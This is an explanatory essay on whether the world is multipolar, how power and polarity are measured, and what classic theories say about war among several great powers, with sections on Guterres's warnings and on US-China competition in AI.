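# Multipolarity without strong multilateral institutions: the risks for peace and for coordination on advanced AI

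## What does the warning say, and what do its terms mean?

Multipolarity is a distribution of power in which three or more states are far stronger than the rest. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether war is more likely in such a world than in one with one or two dominant states, and whether organisations such as the United Nations (UN) affect that likelihood. The debate now also matters for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the governments that compete for military and economic power also compete over AI, and some of its risks cross borders.

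In the September 2025 *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*, António Guterres told the UN General Assembly that the world is becoming multipolar and that this is positive, but that multipolarity without effective multilateral institutions "courts chaos", as Europe learned in the First World War. Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has warned about this since he became Secretary-General in 2017. His warning contains several claims, and people who study war disagree about every one of them.

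### The vocabulary

Most theories of war between states start from *anarchy*, which here means that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them, not that there is disorder. For example, Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly*, called Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a violation of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, but no higher authority could make Russia leave. The UN Security Council comes closest to such an authority. Guterres (2026), in *Secretary-General's press conference on his 2026 priorities*, pointed out that only the Council can adopt decisions on peace and security that bind every member. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto those decisions, so the Council cannot act against the states whose wars would be the worst.

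A *pole* is a state that has far more power than most others and can defend itself without depending on allies. The United States is a pole by any definition. Germany is wealthy but is not a pole, because it relies on the United States and other allies for its defence. A *unipolar* system has one pole, as the world did by most accounts after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. A *bipolar* system has two, as in the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. A *multipolar* system has three or more, as Europe did in 1914, when Britain, France, Germany and Russia were all great powers.

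A *multilateral institution* is a standing set of rules, meetings or bodies through which three or more states agree to conduct some of their relations; the NATO alliance is one. One that is open to all states, such as the UN, is a *universal institution*. Guterres uses a narrower definition. In January 2026 he said that the G20, a forum of large economies, is not a multilateral organisation and called it "an aggregation of countries". The G20 counts under the broader definition because its members meet regularly to coordinate policy. The difference matters because people who want a few powerful states to manage the world's problems and people who think nothing can replace the UN may both say they favour multilateral institutions.

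A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a government builds missile defences to protect its cities. Its neighbour fears that its own missiles no longer deter an attack and builds more of them, which leaves both countries worse off. *Fragmentation* is the splitting of trade, technology, security or rule-making into separate blocs or overlapping groups, as would happen if half the world's phone networks ran on equipment that the other half banned.

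### How Guterres has put it over the years

The 2018 version of the warning contains the most theory. In a speech quoted by China Daily, Guterres told the General Assembly that Europe had been multipolar a century earlier, and that people had thought a balance of power would be enough to keep rivals in check. "It was not," he said. A balance of power results when states arm, or form alliances, against whichever of them grows too strong, and some theorists think it can keep the peace without any institutions. So Guterres named the idea he was arguing against, which he has mostly not done since.

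A few months later, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum (2019), he said that multipolarity might be a factor of equilibrium but not necessarily of peace and security. He had just been discussing the influence of Turkey, Iran and Saudi Arabia in Syria, and how power relations were becoming unclear. In remarks on the website of the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), he similarly said that multipolarity can bring equilibrium or lead to "escalating tensions, fragmentation and worse".

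By 2023 Guterres was calling the move towards multipolarity "in many ways, positive", because it offered new opportunities for justice and balance between countries. But he called for reform of the Security Council, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which still reflect the world of 1945, when many of today's UN members were colonies. He described the choice as "reform or rupture". He also warned of a *Great Fracture*, a split in trade and in economic and financial systems that would threaten the single open internet and bring diverging strategies on AI and potentially clashing security frameworks.

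Guterres's 2024 address was gloomier. According to Radio Free Asia's *World is stuck in 'purgatory of polarity'*, he blamed the shifting landscape of power for the lack of cooperation on humanitarian crises, while the biggest powers worked out a global pecking order. Purgatory is a place one passes through, so the metaphor suggests that the danger lies in the transition from one order to the next. This theory of war differs from one based on the number of great powers.

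Since then he has grown warmer about multipolarity itself. In September 2025 he told the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian bloc that includes China and Russia, that the move towards a multipolar world is both a reality and an opportunity (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for strengthening multilateralism in address to Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, 2025). In January 2026 he went further and said it was important to "accelerate" multipolarity, provided that it was networked and inclusive. The timing probably explains some of this. Nichols (2026) noted in the Reuters report *UN's Guterres* that he spoke a week after US President Donald Trump launched a Board of Peace, which Trump wants to use well beyond its original task in Gaza, and while Trump was reviving the idea that big powers have spheres of influence. Guterres said that neither one power "calling the shots" nor two powers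 dividing up the world would solve global problems. When a reporter asked whom he meant, he named the United States, then mentioned the idea of a world with one pole in the US and another in China.

In September 2026, in his last address to the General Assembly, he described two kinds of multipolar world. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026), a Chinese state news agency's account of the speech, reports that he called the movement towards multipolarity "irreversible" but said its shape was still open. One possibility is "a world of fragmentation and transactionalism", where transactionalism means that governments strike deals case by case for what they can get. He thinks the world is largely heading this way. His alternative is *networked multipolarity*, in which many centres of influence have dense economic, political, social and technological ties and live under a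 common framework of international law. The Great Fracture now had a narrower meaning than in 2023. It meant a division of the world into two rival blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems.

Guterres does not oppose multipolarity. He told the Financial Times, in an interview The Irish Times (2026) also ran, that the rise of middle powers such as India and the Gulf states is "a very positive trend", but that it risks turning into competition and eventually confrontation if global bodies do not change fast enough. He was still making this case to Southeast Asian leaders in November 2026, and he wants the multilateral system to support and represent their region's rising powers, according to Africa Global Village's *At his final ASEAN Summit, Guterres upholds cooperation and action on Myanmar*.

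Guterres has described pre-war Europe inconsistently. In 2023 he said that it "lacked robust multilateral institutions", in 2025 that it had no multilateral institutions at all, and in January 2026 that it lacked *effective* ones. Taken literally, the 2025 claim is false, since the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague dates from 1899. The weaker claims are more plausible but harder to test, because after any war one can say that the institutions were not strong enough.

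The Great Fracture is also a slightly odd fear in a multipolar world, because two rival blocs would be bipolarity or something close to it. Guterres seems to worry about two different futures, one with many powers and weak rules and one with two hostile camps, and he offers networked multipolarity as the solution to both. Evidence that a world of many powers is dangerous would not show that a world of two camps is dangerous too, and some theorists think two camps are safer.

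### Four claims that can be tested

The warning breaks down into these claims:

- The world is becoming multipolar.
- Several great powers without common institutions are prone to conflict.
- Strong institutions would reduce the danger.
- The same holds for AI.

**Is the world becoming multipolar?** Evidence that the United States alone, or the United States and China together, had kept or widened their lead over everyone else would count against this. Guterres's evidence is mixed. In January 2026 he pointed to the shrinking share of developed economies in world output and the fast growth of trade among developing countries. That is relevant, but a multipolar world needs at least three states that can each stand on their own, and a group of growing economies is not a state. In the interview in The Irish Times he pointed instead to Russia's failure to win quickly in Ukraine and the American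 stalemate with Iran. This evidence seems weaker, because the world stayed bipolar after the United States failed in Vietnam in the middle of the Cold War.

**Are several powers without institutions prone to conflict?** Long periods of peace among several great powers with few common institutions would count against the claim that they are. So would a finding that great powers with strong common institutions fought just as often. The war of 1914 cannot settle the matter, because Europe then had many powers and weak institutions but also rigid alliances and other possible causes of war, and one war cannot show which of these caused it. Guterres needs only the claim that, among multipolar systems, those with weak institutions fight more. He does not need the broader claim that multipolar systems are worse than bipolar ones. Testing the narrower claim requires cases in which many great powers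 shared strong institutions, and there are few of them.

Strong institutions would not help if states followed the rules only when they would have behaved that way anyway. This is hard to find out, because governments tend to build institutions with states they already get on with, so peace and institutions can go together without one causing the other. Guterres said in The Irish Times that the UN's greatest service in eight decades was to avoid a war among superpowers. But the superpowers had nuclear weapons for nearly all of that time, and for more than half of it there were only two superpowers. To support his claim, he would have to show that the UN did something that the fear of nuclear war did not.

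He also does not distinguish between an institution's strength and how fairly it represents its members. He calls it unsustainable that three of the five states with a veto are European, and he wants the Security Council to reflect the present weight of different countries. But if new permanent members also got vetoes, the Council would be easier to block, even though it would be more representative. In January Guterres said that a network of new trade agreements, such as those of the European Union with India and Indonesia, could create the conditions for strong institutions. In September, according to Xinhua, he said that a networked world requires a strong multilateral system. Both may be true, but then it is unclear whether the networks or the institutions have to come first.

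Guterres later recalled that when he mentioned AI in his 2017 address, only two other leaders did. His requests have since become more specific. In September 2026 he asked the leading countries to share information on emerging safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards, according to *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026). He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. By November he was asking states to develop one by the following year, according to a Romanian news report, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* (Digi24).

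Evidence that rivals can contain the risks through direct deals, without a universal body, would count against extending the warning in this way. So would evidence that a universal body existed but could not tell who was complying. The UN chief's own analogy points towards direct deals. The Korea Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* quotes him urging AI rivals to come together "to manage shared existential risks", as the Cold War rivals did. There were two of those rivals, and they negotiated the main limits on their nuclear arsenals with each other.

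The vocabulary of poles also fits AI badly because it leaves out companies. Guterres said in January that perhaps the greatest transfer of power of our times is from governments to private technology companies. If companies largely decide how fast AI develops, the number of great powers explains less than it did in 1914.

### Who disagrees, and about what

*Institutionalists* think that states can cooperate under anarchy when institutions let them monitor each other and give them reason to expect future dealings, so that they would lose more than they gain by cheating. Their view is the closest to Guterres's, though many would accept bodies much smaller than the UN.

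*Structural realists* hold that anarchy and the distribution of power drive what states do, and that institutions mostly do what their strongest members want. Many of them agree that a multipolar world is dangerous, but they expect Guterres's remedy to fail when rivalry is worst.

Defenders of multipolarity, including the governments of China and Russia, argue that a spread of power checks domination and gives smaller states a chance to choose their partners. They think the trouble comes from a leading power that will not share control, and that regional bodies can keep order just as well as the institutions that the victors of the Second World War designed.

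Other scholars deny that the world is multipolar, because the United States and China, or by some measures the United States alone, remain far ahead of any other country. If they are right, the Cold War or the 1990s would be a better comparison than the Europe of 1914.

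## Is the world multipolar now?

Hardly anyone disputes that more countries have serious economic and military power today than in 1991. People disagree about whether any country besides the United States has enough power to be a pole. The answer depends on how one measures power, and even more on how much power one thinks a pole needs.

### How scholars measure power

For decades, people who studied war statistically relied on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a state's share of the world total on six indicators: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. This made sense when winning wars depended on steel and conscripts, but it has produced odd results since. Lind (2024) points out in *International Security* that CINC put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the 1970s, just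 as it was falling behind in technology. The index also put China close to parity with the United States in the 1980s and ranked India third in the world in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, is simpler, but it can be compared between countries either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences, such as the lower cost of haircuts and soldiers in China than in the United States. The choice determines which country has the largest economy. Statistics Times (2026), using projections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts the United States $11.2 trillion ahead of China at market rates in 2026 and China $11.7 trillion ahead at PPP. PPP is probably the better guide to how many soldiers and home-built ships China can pay for, while market rates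 are probably the better guide to how much oil and foreign technology it can buy.

Market exchange rates also move for reasons that have little to do with power. Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* reproduced IMF figures that had India on course to be the fourth-largest economy in 2026, at $4.5 trillion. By April the IMF ranked it sixth, at $4.15 trillion, according to Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026*. Business Today (2026) explains that exchange rates can push a country down this ranking even when its economy is healthy.

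The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), the usual source for military spending, estimates that the United States spent $954 billion in 2025, a third of the world total and more than the next six countries combined. The European Union (EU) is hard to include in this comparison because it has no army of its own, though its economy is slightly larger than China's, according to *The Multipolar Delusion* (Mohan, 2026). The closest SIPRI figure is for NATO's European members, which include Britain and Turkey, both outside the EU, but not the neutral EU members Ireland and Austria.

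| | GDP in 2026, market rates | Military spending in 2025 | Spending compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31.8 trillion | $954 billion | 100% |
| China | $20.7 trillion | $336 billion (estimate) | 35% |
| Russia | $2.5 trillion | $190 billion (estimate) | 20% |
| India | $4.15–4.5 trillion | $92 billion | 10% |
| EU | slightly above China | $559 billion (European NATO) | 59% |

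These military figures use market exchange rates too, so they understate what China gets for its money. Lind cites an estimate that adjusting for local prices would add well over $100 billion to the Chinese total. China's military budget also excludes its coast guard, which takes part in its territorial disputes.

Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, makes a different objection, that these totals ignore the cost of a large population. A poor country of a billion people has to feed, police and govern them before it can pay for aircraft carriers. Qing China had an economy several times the size of Britain's when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War. Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which gives a higher score to countries that are both large and rich. Lind finds that China has 36 per cent of American economic power on this measure, although its GDP at PPP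 is 130 per cent of America's.

Even this depends on the exchange rate. At market rates, China's economy is about 65 per cent the size of America's. China has about four times as many people, so its GDP per head is about 16 per cent of the American level. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 11 per cent. The same calculation gives around half of one per cent for India, where GDP per head is less than $3,000, compared with about $85,000 in the United States.

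### How much power makes a pole?

A score of 36 per cent, or 11, means little without a threshold, and most people who argue about polarity never give one. Lind looked for one in history by taking a list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 that scholars broadly agree on and comparing each, decade by decade, with the leading state (Britain in the nineteenth century, then the United States). The middle half of these great powers had between 17 and 45 per cent of the leader's GDP and between 8 and 28 per cent of its score on Beckley's measure. Their military spending was between 23 and 105 per cent of the leader's, while that of middle powers was mostly between 2 and 13 per cent.

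GDP per head alone is a poor guide to a country's power. Many small countries are rich. Japan before the Second World War and the Soviet Union were fairly poor, yet they built some of the most advanced weapons of their time.

Great powers have therefore often been much weaker than the leader. The Soviet Union kept up a rivalry with the United States for four decades with an economy that, at its peak, was 44 per cent the size of the American one (Lind also gives 37 per cent). China qualifies as a great power on every measure Lind uses. It spends about 1.7 per cent of its GDP on its military, compared with the Soviet Union's 12 to 14 per cent, so it could expand its military much further.

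Using figures for 2023, Lind placed Russia far below the military threshold. By 2025 Russia was spending 20 per cent as much as the United States, just short of her threshold of 23 per cent. Part of the change is due to accounting. SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending, so recorded US spending was lower because the United States approved no new funding for military aid to Ukraine in 2025. Russia is also spending 7.5 per cent of its GDP on its military while at war, which it may not be able to sustain.

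Lind also doubted that Germany would go through with even a modest build-up, but its military spending rose by 24 per cent in 2025 and it has pledged to reach 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2029. At the current size of its economy, that would be about $185 billion, or 19 per cent of current US spending, so Germany would still fall short.

Lind's test sets too low a bar for identifying poles. She counts Italy as a great power, and she lists six great powers for the Cold War: the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain, France and Germany. Almost everyone calls the Cold War bipolar, so not every great power on her list can be a pole. Lind addresses this problem by adding a rule for superpowers, which must be among the strongest states and far ahead of the next strongest.

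China meets this rule easily on GDP, with an economy almost four times the size of Germany's. But the United States spends 2.8 times as much as China on its military, and China spends only 1.8 times as much as Russia. There are therefore two dominant powers by GDP but only one by military spending, which explains a good deal of the disagreement.

### Can one number settle it?

Statistical studies of war often avoid counting poles and use a measure of how concentrated power is. The best known comes from James Lee Ray and J. David Singer, who published it in 1973. Take the major powers, work out what share of their combined capabilities each one has, and square the shares. With N major powers:

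concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

The result is 0 if all the powers are equal and 1 if one of them has everything.

Suppose five powers have 45, 45, 5, 3 and 2 per cent, a clearly bipolar system. The squared shares add up to 0.4088. Subtracting 1/5 leaves 0.2088, dividing by 4/5 gives 0.261, and the square root is about 0.51. Now suppose that one power has 60 per cent and the other four have 10 each. The squared shares add up to 0.40, and the same steps give 0.20, then 0.25, and finally 0.50. The scores are almost the same even though the first system has two dominant powers and the second has one, so a study that uses the index to measure polarity will mix up systems that theorists expect to behave differently.

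The five largest military spenders of 2025 (the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India) score about 0.47, which is consistent with either interpretation. Counting NATO's European members as one state in place of Germany lowers the score to 0.36. Whether Europe is counted as one power or thirty therefore matters more than any refinement of the formula, and the formula cannot determine which count is right.

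### The rival readings

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth of Dartmouth argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the world is still unipolar. They accept that the United States is less dominant than it was 20 years ago, but they place it safely above China and far above every other country. They also see little of the balancing against strong rivals that shaped earlier multipolar and bipolar periods.

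China's military spending has risen for 31 years in a row but has stayed at about 1.7 per cent of GDP, so spending has only kept pace with the economy. The build-up looks like balancing, but China has so far not strained to match the United States as the Soviet Union did. In a reply on the Cato Institute's website, the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson argues that the article's own preferred indicators show that unipolarity is over. He agrees that the United States is the most powerful country but does not think this makes it the only pole.

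C. Raja Mohan, an Indian scholar of foreign policy, also thinks the world is unipolar, and he has a very demanding definition of a pole. A pole has to project military force globally, lead in technology, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks. China falls short because it lacks bases and allies abroad and few people outside China use its currency.

Mohan mostly cites how other countries behaved in 2025 and early 2026. When Trump imposed tariffs across the board, the EU gave in, while Japan and South Korea each promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. When American forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, China and Russia condemned the seizure but could do nothing about it.

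This shows that the United States can do a great deal to weaker countries, but so could both superpowers in the Cold War, when the world is usually called bipolar. The Soviet Union crushed Hungary's uprising in 1956, and the United States did not stop it. By Mohan's standard, the Soviet Union might well not have counted as a pole, since it provided few public goods and its economy was less than half the size of America's. He also reports that China answered the tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and that this led the United States to negotiate. One would expect a second pole to behave this way. Mohan was writing before the American stalemate with Iran that Guterres has cited, although he did allow that a quagmire abroad might restrain Trump.

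Beckley reached a similar view in February 2026 by looking at regions. He thinks the United States has the only consolidated sphere of influence and everywhere else is contested. China and Russia can frighten their neighbours but cannot control them.

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, accepts much of this. Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) describe the United States as the only state that dominates its own region, and they want it to keep China from becoming another. Yet Mearsheimer has argued since 2019 that the system is moving from unipolarity to multipolarity. These views are compatible because he counts a state as a great power if it could put up a serious fight against the strongest state in an all-out conventional war, a standard that at least two states meet today. The late political scientist Nuno Monteiro required much more. His standard, which only one state meets today, was the ability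 to sustain military operations in another region without help, on a scale similar to the strongest state's.

Randall Schweller, another realist, calls the present system *unbalanced bipolarity*, meaning that there are two poles, one clearly ahead. In *Neorealism's Power and Restraint*, Schweller (2022) wrote that the United States still exceeded China in every important category of power but that the gap was narrowing. In *A Meaningless but Stable Future*, the last chapter of his book *Broken Cycle*, Schweller (2026) expects unbalanced bipolarity to continue alongside many lesser centres of influence and an emerging multipolarity within regions. This seems sensible, since a country such as India can matter enormously in South Asia without being a global pole.

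Barry Posen, who has argued since 2009 that unipolarity is giving way to multipolarity, says that polarity does not require equality, noting that the Soviet economy was barely comparable to the American one for most of the Cold War. In a Foreign Affairs (2025) discussion, Emma Ashford was sure that unipolarity is over but thought it much more debatable whether the world is now bipolar or multipolar. She leans towards "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China stand out but many regional powers also affect world affairs. *Assumption Testing*, a 2023 paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, uses the same label and finds little evidence that such a world would be worse for American interests.

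Ashford is right about the influence of regional powers, but calling them poles stretches the meaning of the term. Saudi Arabia affects oil prices everywhere but still relies on the United States for protection. Regional powers also had influence during the Cold War, so by this standard that period would have been multipolar too.

A better argument for multipolarity is that Russia has enough nuclear weapons to defend itself without allies, and its military spending has nearly reached the normal range for a great power. But Russia failed to defeat Ukraine, and it depends on China for machine tools and other goods it needs for the war. Lind thinks nuclear weapons are not enough to make a state a great power, and if they were, Pakistan and North Korea could claim to be great powers too.

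Europe has the money to be a pole but does not act as one state, and Mohan expects it to rely on American military power for many years. So the evidence best fits a world with two poles, with the United States well ahead of China in military reach. Guterres's claim that the world is *becoming* multipolar is easier to defend. Military spending outside the United States grew by 9.2 per cent in 2025, and the American share of the world total has fallen steadily since 2020. But much of the recent growth is in Europe, and that growth will create another pole only if Europeans learn to use their forces together.

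### What governments mean by the word

Governments talk about multipolarity far more confidently than scholars do, partly because they use the word to describe the world they want. In 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said America's time as the only superpower was "not normal" and that the world would tend towards multipolarity. Mohan thinks the Trump administration uses the idea to drop the responsibilities of leadership while keeping the power, rather than to admit weakness.

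China and Russia are working to bring about a multipolar world. They declared a strategic partnership in the late 1990s, and later formed the BRICS group with Brazil, India and South Africa, in the hope of ending American dominance sooner. They therefore have a reason to claim that the world is multipolar before it is.

India uses the word with a different rival in mind. Its ministers often say that a multipolar world requires a multipolar Asia, by which they mean an Asia that China does not dominate. India has border disputes with both China and Pakistan, and Mohan expects it to need American help for some time. It would like the world to have more poles, but not if that meant losing the support of the United States, the strongest one.

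### How many poles are there in AI?

Fewer countries compete at the top in AI. The strongest public models of late 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Mohan says that American firms dominate both AI and semiconductors. Lind calls China and the United States the two global leaders in AI and other emerging technologies, and she quotes a 2023 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that China led high-impact research in most of the critical fields it tracked. These judgements are compatible, because a country can publish the best research without having the best products.

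Russia is the most plausible third pole in military terms, but it has fallen too far behind in AI to qualify. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warn in *The AI Divide* that competition between the United States and China could leave most other countries behind.

Lind's argument about GDP per head helps to explain why China can compete here despite its modest average income. The national average obscures the most advanced parts of China's economy, including Beijing and Shanghai, which have about 50 million people and are much richer than the rest of the country. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends much more on a small number of researchers and very large sums of money than on the typical citizen's income.

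Production of the leading AI chips depends heavily on Taiwan and the Netherlands, neither of which is a pole by any definition. Taiwan, for example, spent $18 billion on its military in 2025, about 5 per cent of what China spent. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. China makes chips of its own and is improving despite American export controls, according to Lind, but it has not been able to get those controls lifted. The United States, in turn, needs Chinese rare earths for many advanced components.

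The United States and China lead in AI, but both depend on other countries for things they cannot quickly replace. In the Cold War, by contrast, each superpower could build its bombs and missiles without the other's permission, which made both of them poles in the strict sense.

Computing power is also hard to assign to countries. A data centre that an American company runs in the Gulf counts towards the host's total by location but the American total by ownership. The host government can seize the building or cut off the electricity, but the company controls the software and the US government can restrict the supply of new chips. Ownership is probably the better guide for most purposes, and counting that way gives the United States a larger share.

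AI is therefore closer to bipolar than the rest of world politics, mainly because no third country has an AI industry comparable to China's. The military gap is smaller, since Russia spends more than half as much as China on its military.

All of this counts what companies own as belonging to countries. The US government relies on private firms to build frontier models and for much of what it knows about the risks. In the Cold War, by contrast, it owned its nuclear weapons and directed the laboratories that designed them. China's ruling party has more control over its companies, but companies train most of the leading models there too.

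This does not make the companies poles, because they have no territory or armies, and a determined government can tell them what to sell and to whom, as American chip controls show. But company executives decide most of what gets built and when to release it, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would limit AI only as far as each government is able and willing to control its own companies.

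## Do more great powers make war more likely?

In 1964 political scientists published two opposite answers to this question, and most later work starts from them. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two great powers to several. Kenneth Waltz argued that two is the safest number. If the world now has two great powers and is slowly gaining others, the danger of war is growing according to Waltz's theory and falling according to Deutsch and Singer's.

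### The case for several powers

Two powers have only one relationship, so every dispute sets the same two sides against each other and each comes to see the other as the enemy. N powers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so three powers form three pairs and five form ten. Deutsch and Singer expected these extra relationships to cut across one another. A government that quarrels with a neighbour over a border may need that neighbour's help against another state, and states with no stake in the quarrel can mediate.

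Frank Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but had a reason to reconcile because they shared an enemy in Israel. But governments can also exploit shared hostility. The Soviet Union overcame some of the Arab world's distaste for communism by arming militant states against Israel, which helped Moscow and made the region more dangerous.

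Deutsch and Singer also argued that governments have limited attention. With N powers, each rival gets on average 1/(N − 1) of a state's attention, which is all of it with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. This should slow arms races. The British mathematician Lewis Richardson had modelled an arms race as a loop in which each side's spending rises in response to the other's. A government watching four rivals will respond less strongly to any one of them.

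But more pairs also mean more places where a war could start, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. Suppose the risk of war in each pair is proportional to the attention one state pays the other. Five powers then have ten pairs with a quarter of the risk each, and the total risk is two and a half times that of a two-power world. Now suppose that it takes two to escalate, so the risk depends on one side's attention multiplied by the other's. Each pair then has a sixteenth of the risk, and the total for N powers, compared with two, is:

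N(N − 1)/2 × 1/(N − 1)² = N ÷ 2(N − 1)

For five powers this comes to 0.63, and it never falls below one half for any number of powers. So five powers can be safer than two or much more dangerous, depending on a modest change in the assumptions.

Deutsch and Singer relied on something closer to a threshold, a minimum share of attention that a state must give a rival before it starts to behave in ways that lead to war. If the threshold were 30 per cent and states divided their attention evenly among their rivals, no pair among five powers would reach it, because each rival would get 25 per cent, but every pair among four would, at 33 per cent. Governments do not spread their attention evenly, however, and a state with four rivals can easily spend most of its time worrying about the one next door.

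They did not think multipolarity was safe forever, either. Great powers drop out, as in Italy, where the number of city states fell from 70 or 80 to ten between 1300 and 1527. They expected multipolar systems to destroy themselves in the long run, and hoped that loosening the tight bipolarity of the 1950s would allow time to find a more dependable basis for world order. This is closer to Guterres's position than one would expect of the leading defenders of multipolarity.

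### The case for two powers

Waltz accepted that several powers divide each other's attention, but he thought this was dangerous. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he argued that when there are many powers, it is unclear who threatens whom and who is supposed to respond. An ambitious government can then hope to expand step by step without uniting the others against it, as Hitler did. With only two powers, both are clear. In 1938, Neville Chamberlain could dismiss the Czechoslovakia crisis as a quarrel between distant people the British knew nothing about. Harry Truman could not say the same of Korea in 1950, because nobody else was going to stop a Soviet ally there.

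Waltz (2000) also stressed that comparing states' capabilities is harder when there are more of them, because it requires guessing how strong each coalition would be and whether it would hold together.

He conceded that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he considered this better than miscalculation. Overreaction wastes money on arms and may lead to limited wars, whereas miscalculation can let a threat grow until the great powers have to fight. He even thought the absence of crises was a worse sign than their presence, because a crisis means that somebody is resisting. This view rather understates the harm done during the Cold War. The wars in Korea and Vietnam were limited mainly for the United States and the Soviet Union, and they killed millions of people.

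Another part of Waltz's argument fits the present poorly. He expected two very large powers to trade little with each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and so to have less to quarrel about. The United States and China trade a great deal, and each has used the other's dependence to put pressure on it.

Deutsch and Singer disagree with Waltz about what governments do when they are unsure who would join a war against them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, later argued that this depends on the leader's attitude to risk, because a leader who dislikes risk will hold back and one who likes it will gamble. If he is right, adding great powers makes the world more uncertain but need not make it more or less peaceful.

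### How alliances fail

Waltz argues that when allies are roughly equal, each needs the others to survive, so none can let another lose. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder's *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) calls this *chain-ganging*, after a chain gang in which one member stumbles off a cliff and drags the rest along. The most famous example is Germany's support for Austria-Hungary in 1914, but Wayman finds the same pattern in ancient Greece. Corinth, an ally of Sparta, fell into a dispute with Corcyra, a friend of Athens. Athens could not let Corinth capture Corcyra's navy, and Sparta needed Corinth's wealth. Leaders in both cities tried to arbitrate, but Athens and Sparta still went to war.

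A much stronger ally is freer to oppose its partners. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do so because they needed American protection far more than America needed theirs.

Several powers can also make the opposite mistake, *buck-passing*, where each leaves it to another to stop an aggressor. After Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some British and French leaders later hoped that Germany and Russia would hold each other in check or fight to the finish. Waltz thought neither mistake was likely with two powers, because a superpower can survive without its small allies and has nobody to pass the buck to.

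Christensen and Snyder largely agreed with Waltz, but objected that his theory predicts both too much loyalty to allies and too little, so a government cannot use it to decide which mistake to guard against. They argued that the answer depends on whether generals believe attack or defence has the advantage. If generals think attack is easy, they expect that an ally could collapse within weeks, so its partners promise to fight from the first day. If they think defence is easy, they expect that the ally can probably hold out alone while the aggressor wears itself down, so its partners wait.

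These beliefs can be badly wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders overestimated the advantage of attacking, partly because recent wars had been short and partly because soldiers, who tend to favour offensives, had too much influence. By the late 1930s leaders remembered the trenches and underestimated that advantage, just when technology had made attacking much easier. Christensen and Snyder found little evidence that governments in the 1930s avoided firm alliances simply because they blamed such alliances for the First World War, though their search for it was not very thorough.

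*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) rejects both the logic of chain-ganging and its main example, drawing on research about how allies restrain each other. A case from Christensen and Snyder's own history supports this criticism. During a Balkan crisis in late 1912, the French leader Raymond Poincaré promised that France would fight if Russia did. Russia still held back, mostly because its leaders did not think the situation especially dangerous and believed Germany was restraining Austria. Their military supplies were also too low for a war. So an ally's promise can remove one reason for caution without causing a war.

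Mason Richey (2020) applies the theory to Asia in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, and expects American allies to lose much of their room to hedge between the United States and China. But these allies are far weaker than the United States, so by Waltz's reasoning it should be able to restrain them. Their position is closer to Britain's at Suez than to Austria-Hungary's in 1914.

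### Does it matter how equal the powers are?

Mearsheimer, like Waltz, prefers a world with two great powers. He argues that when there are more, more pairs could fight, two powers can gang up on a third, and states miscalculate more often. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he also distinguished *balanced multipolarity*, in which no state is strong enough to try to dominate its region, from *unbalanced multipolarity*, in which one is. He considers unbalanced multipolarity the most dangerous arrangement because the strongest state is tempted to try to dominate the others, and they are frightened enough to fight it early.

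In Mearsheimer's survey of Europe since 1792, the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars took place under unbalanced multipolarity. The last of these periods is weak evidence, because he dates it from 1939, the year the Second World War began, so it could hardly have been peaceful. The Stimson Center is much less worried about unbalanced multipolarity, but its paper counts as poles influential regional powers that Mearsheimer's standard excludes.

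Three powers may be a special case. In 1986 the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued that three roughly equal powers should be peaceful, because if one attacks another, the third has to rescue the victim or face a much stronger rival. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a recent article on ancient empires, argues the opposite, because if two of the three combine, the third has nobody left to turn to. Any friendliness between two powers therefore looks like a threat to the third.

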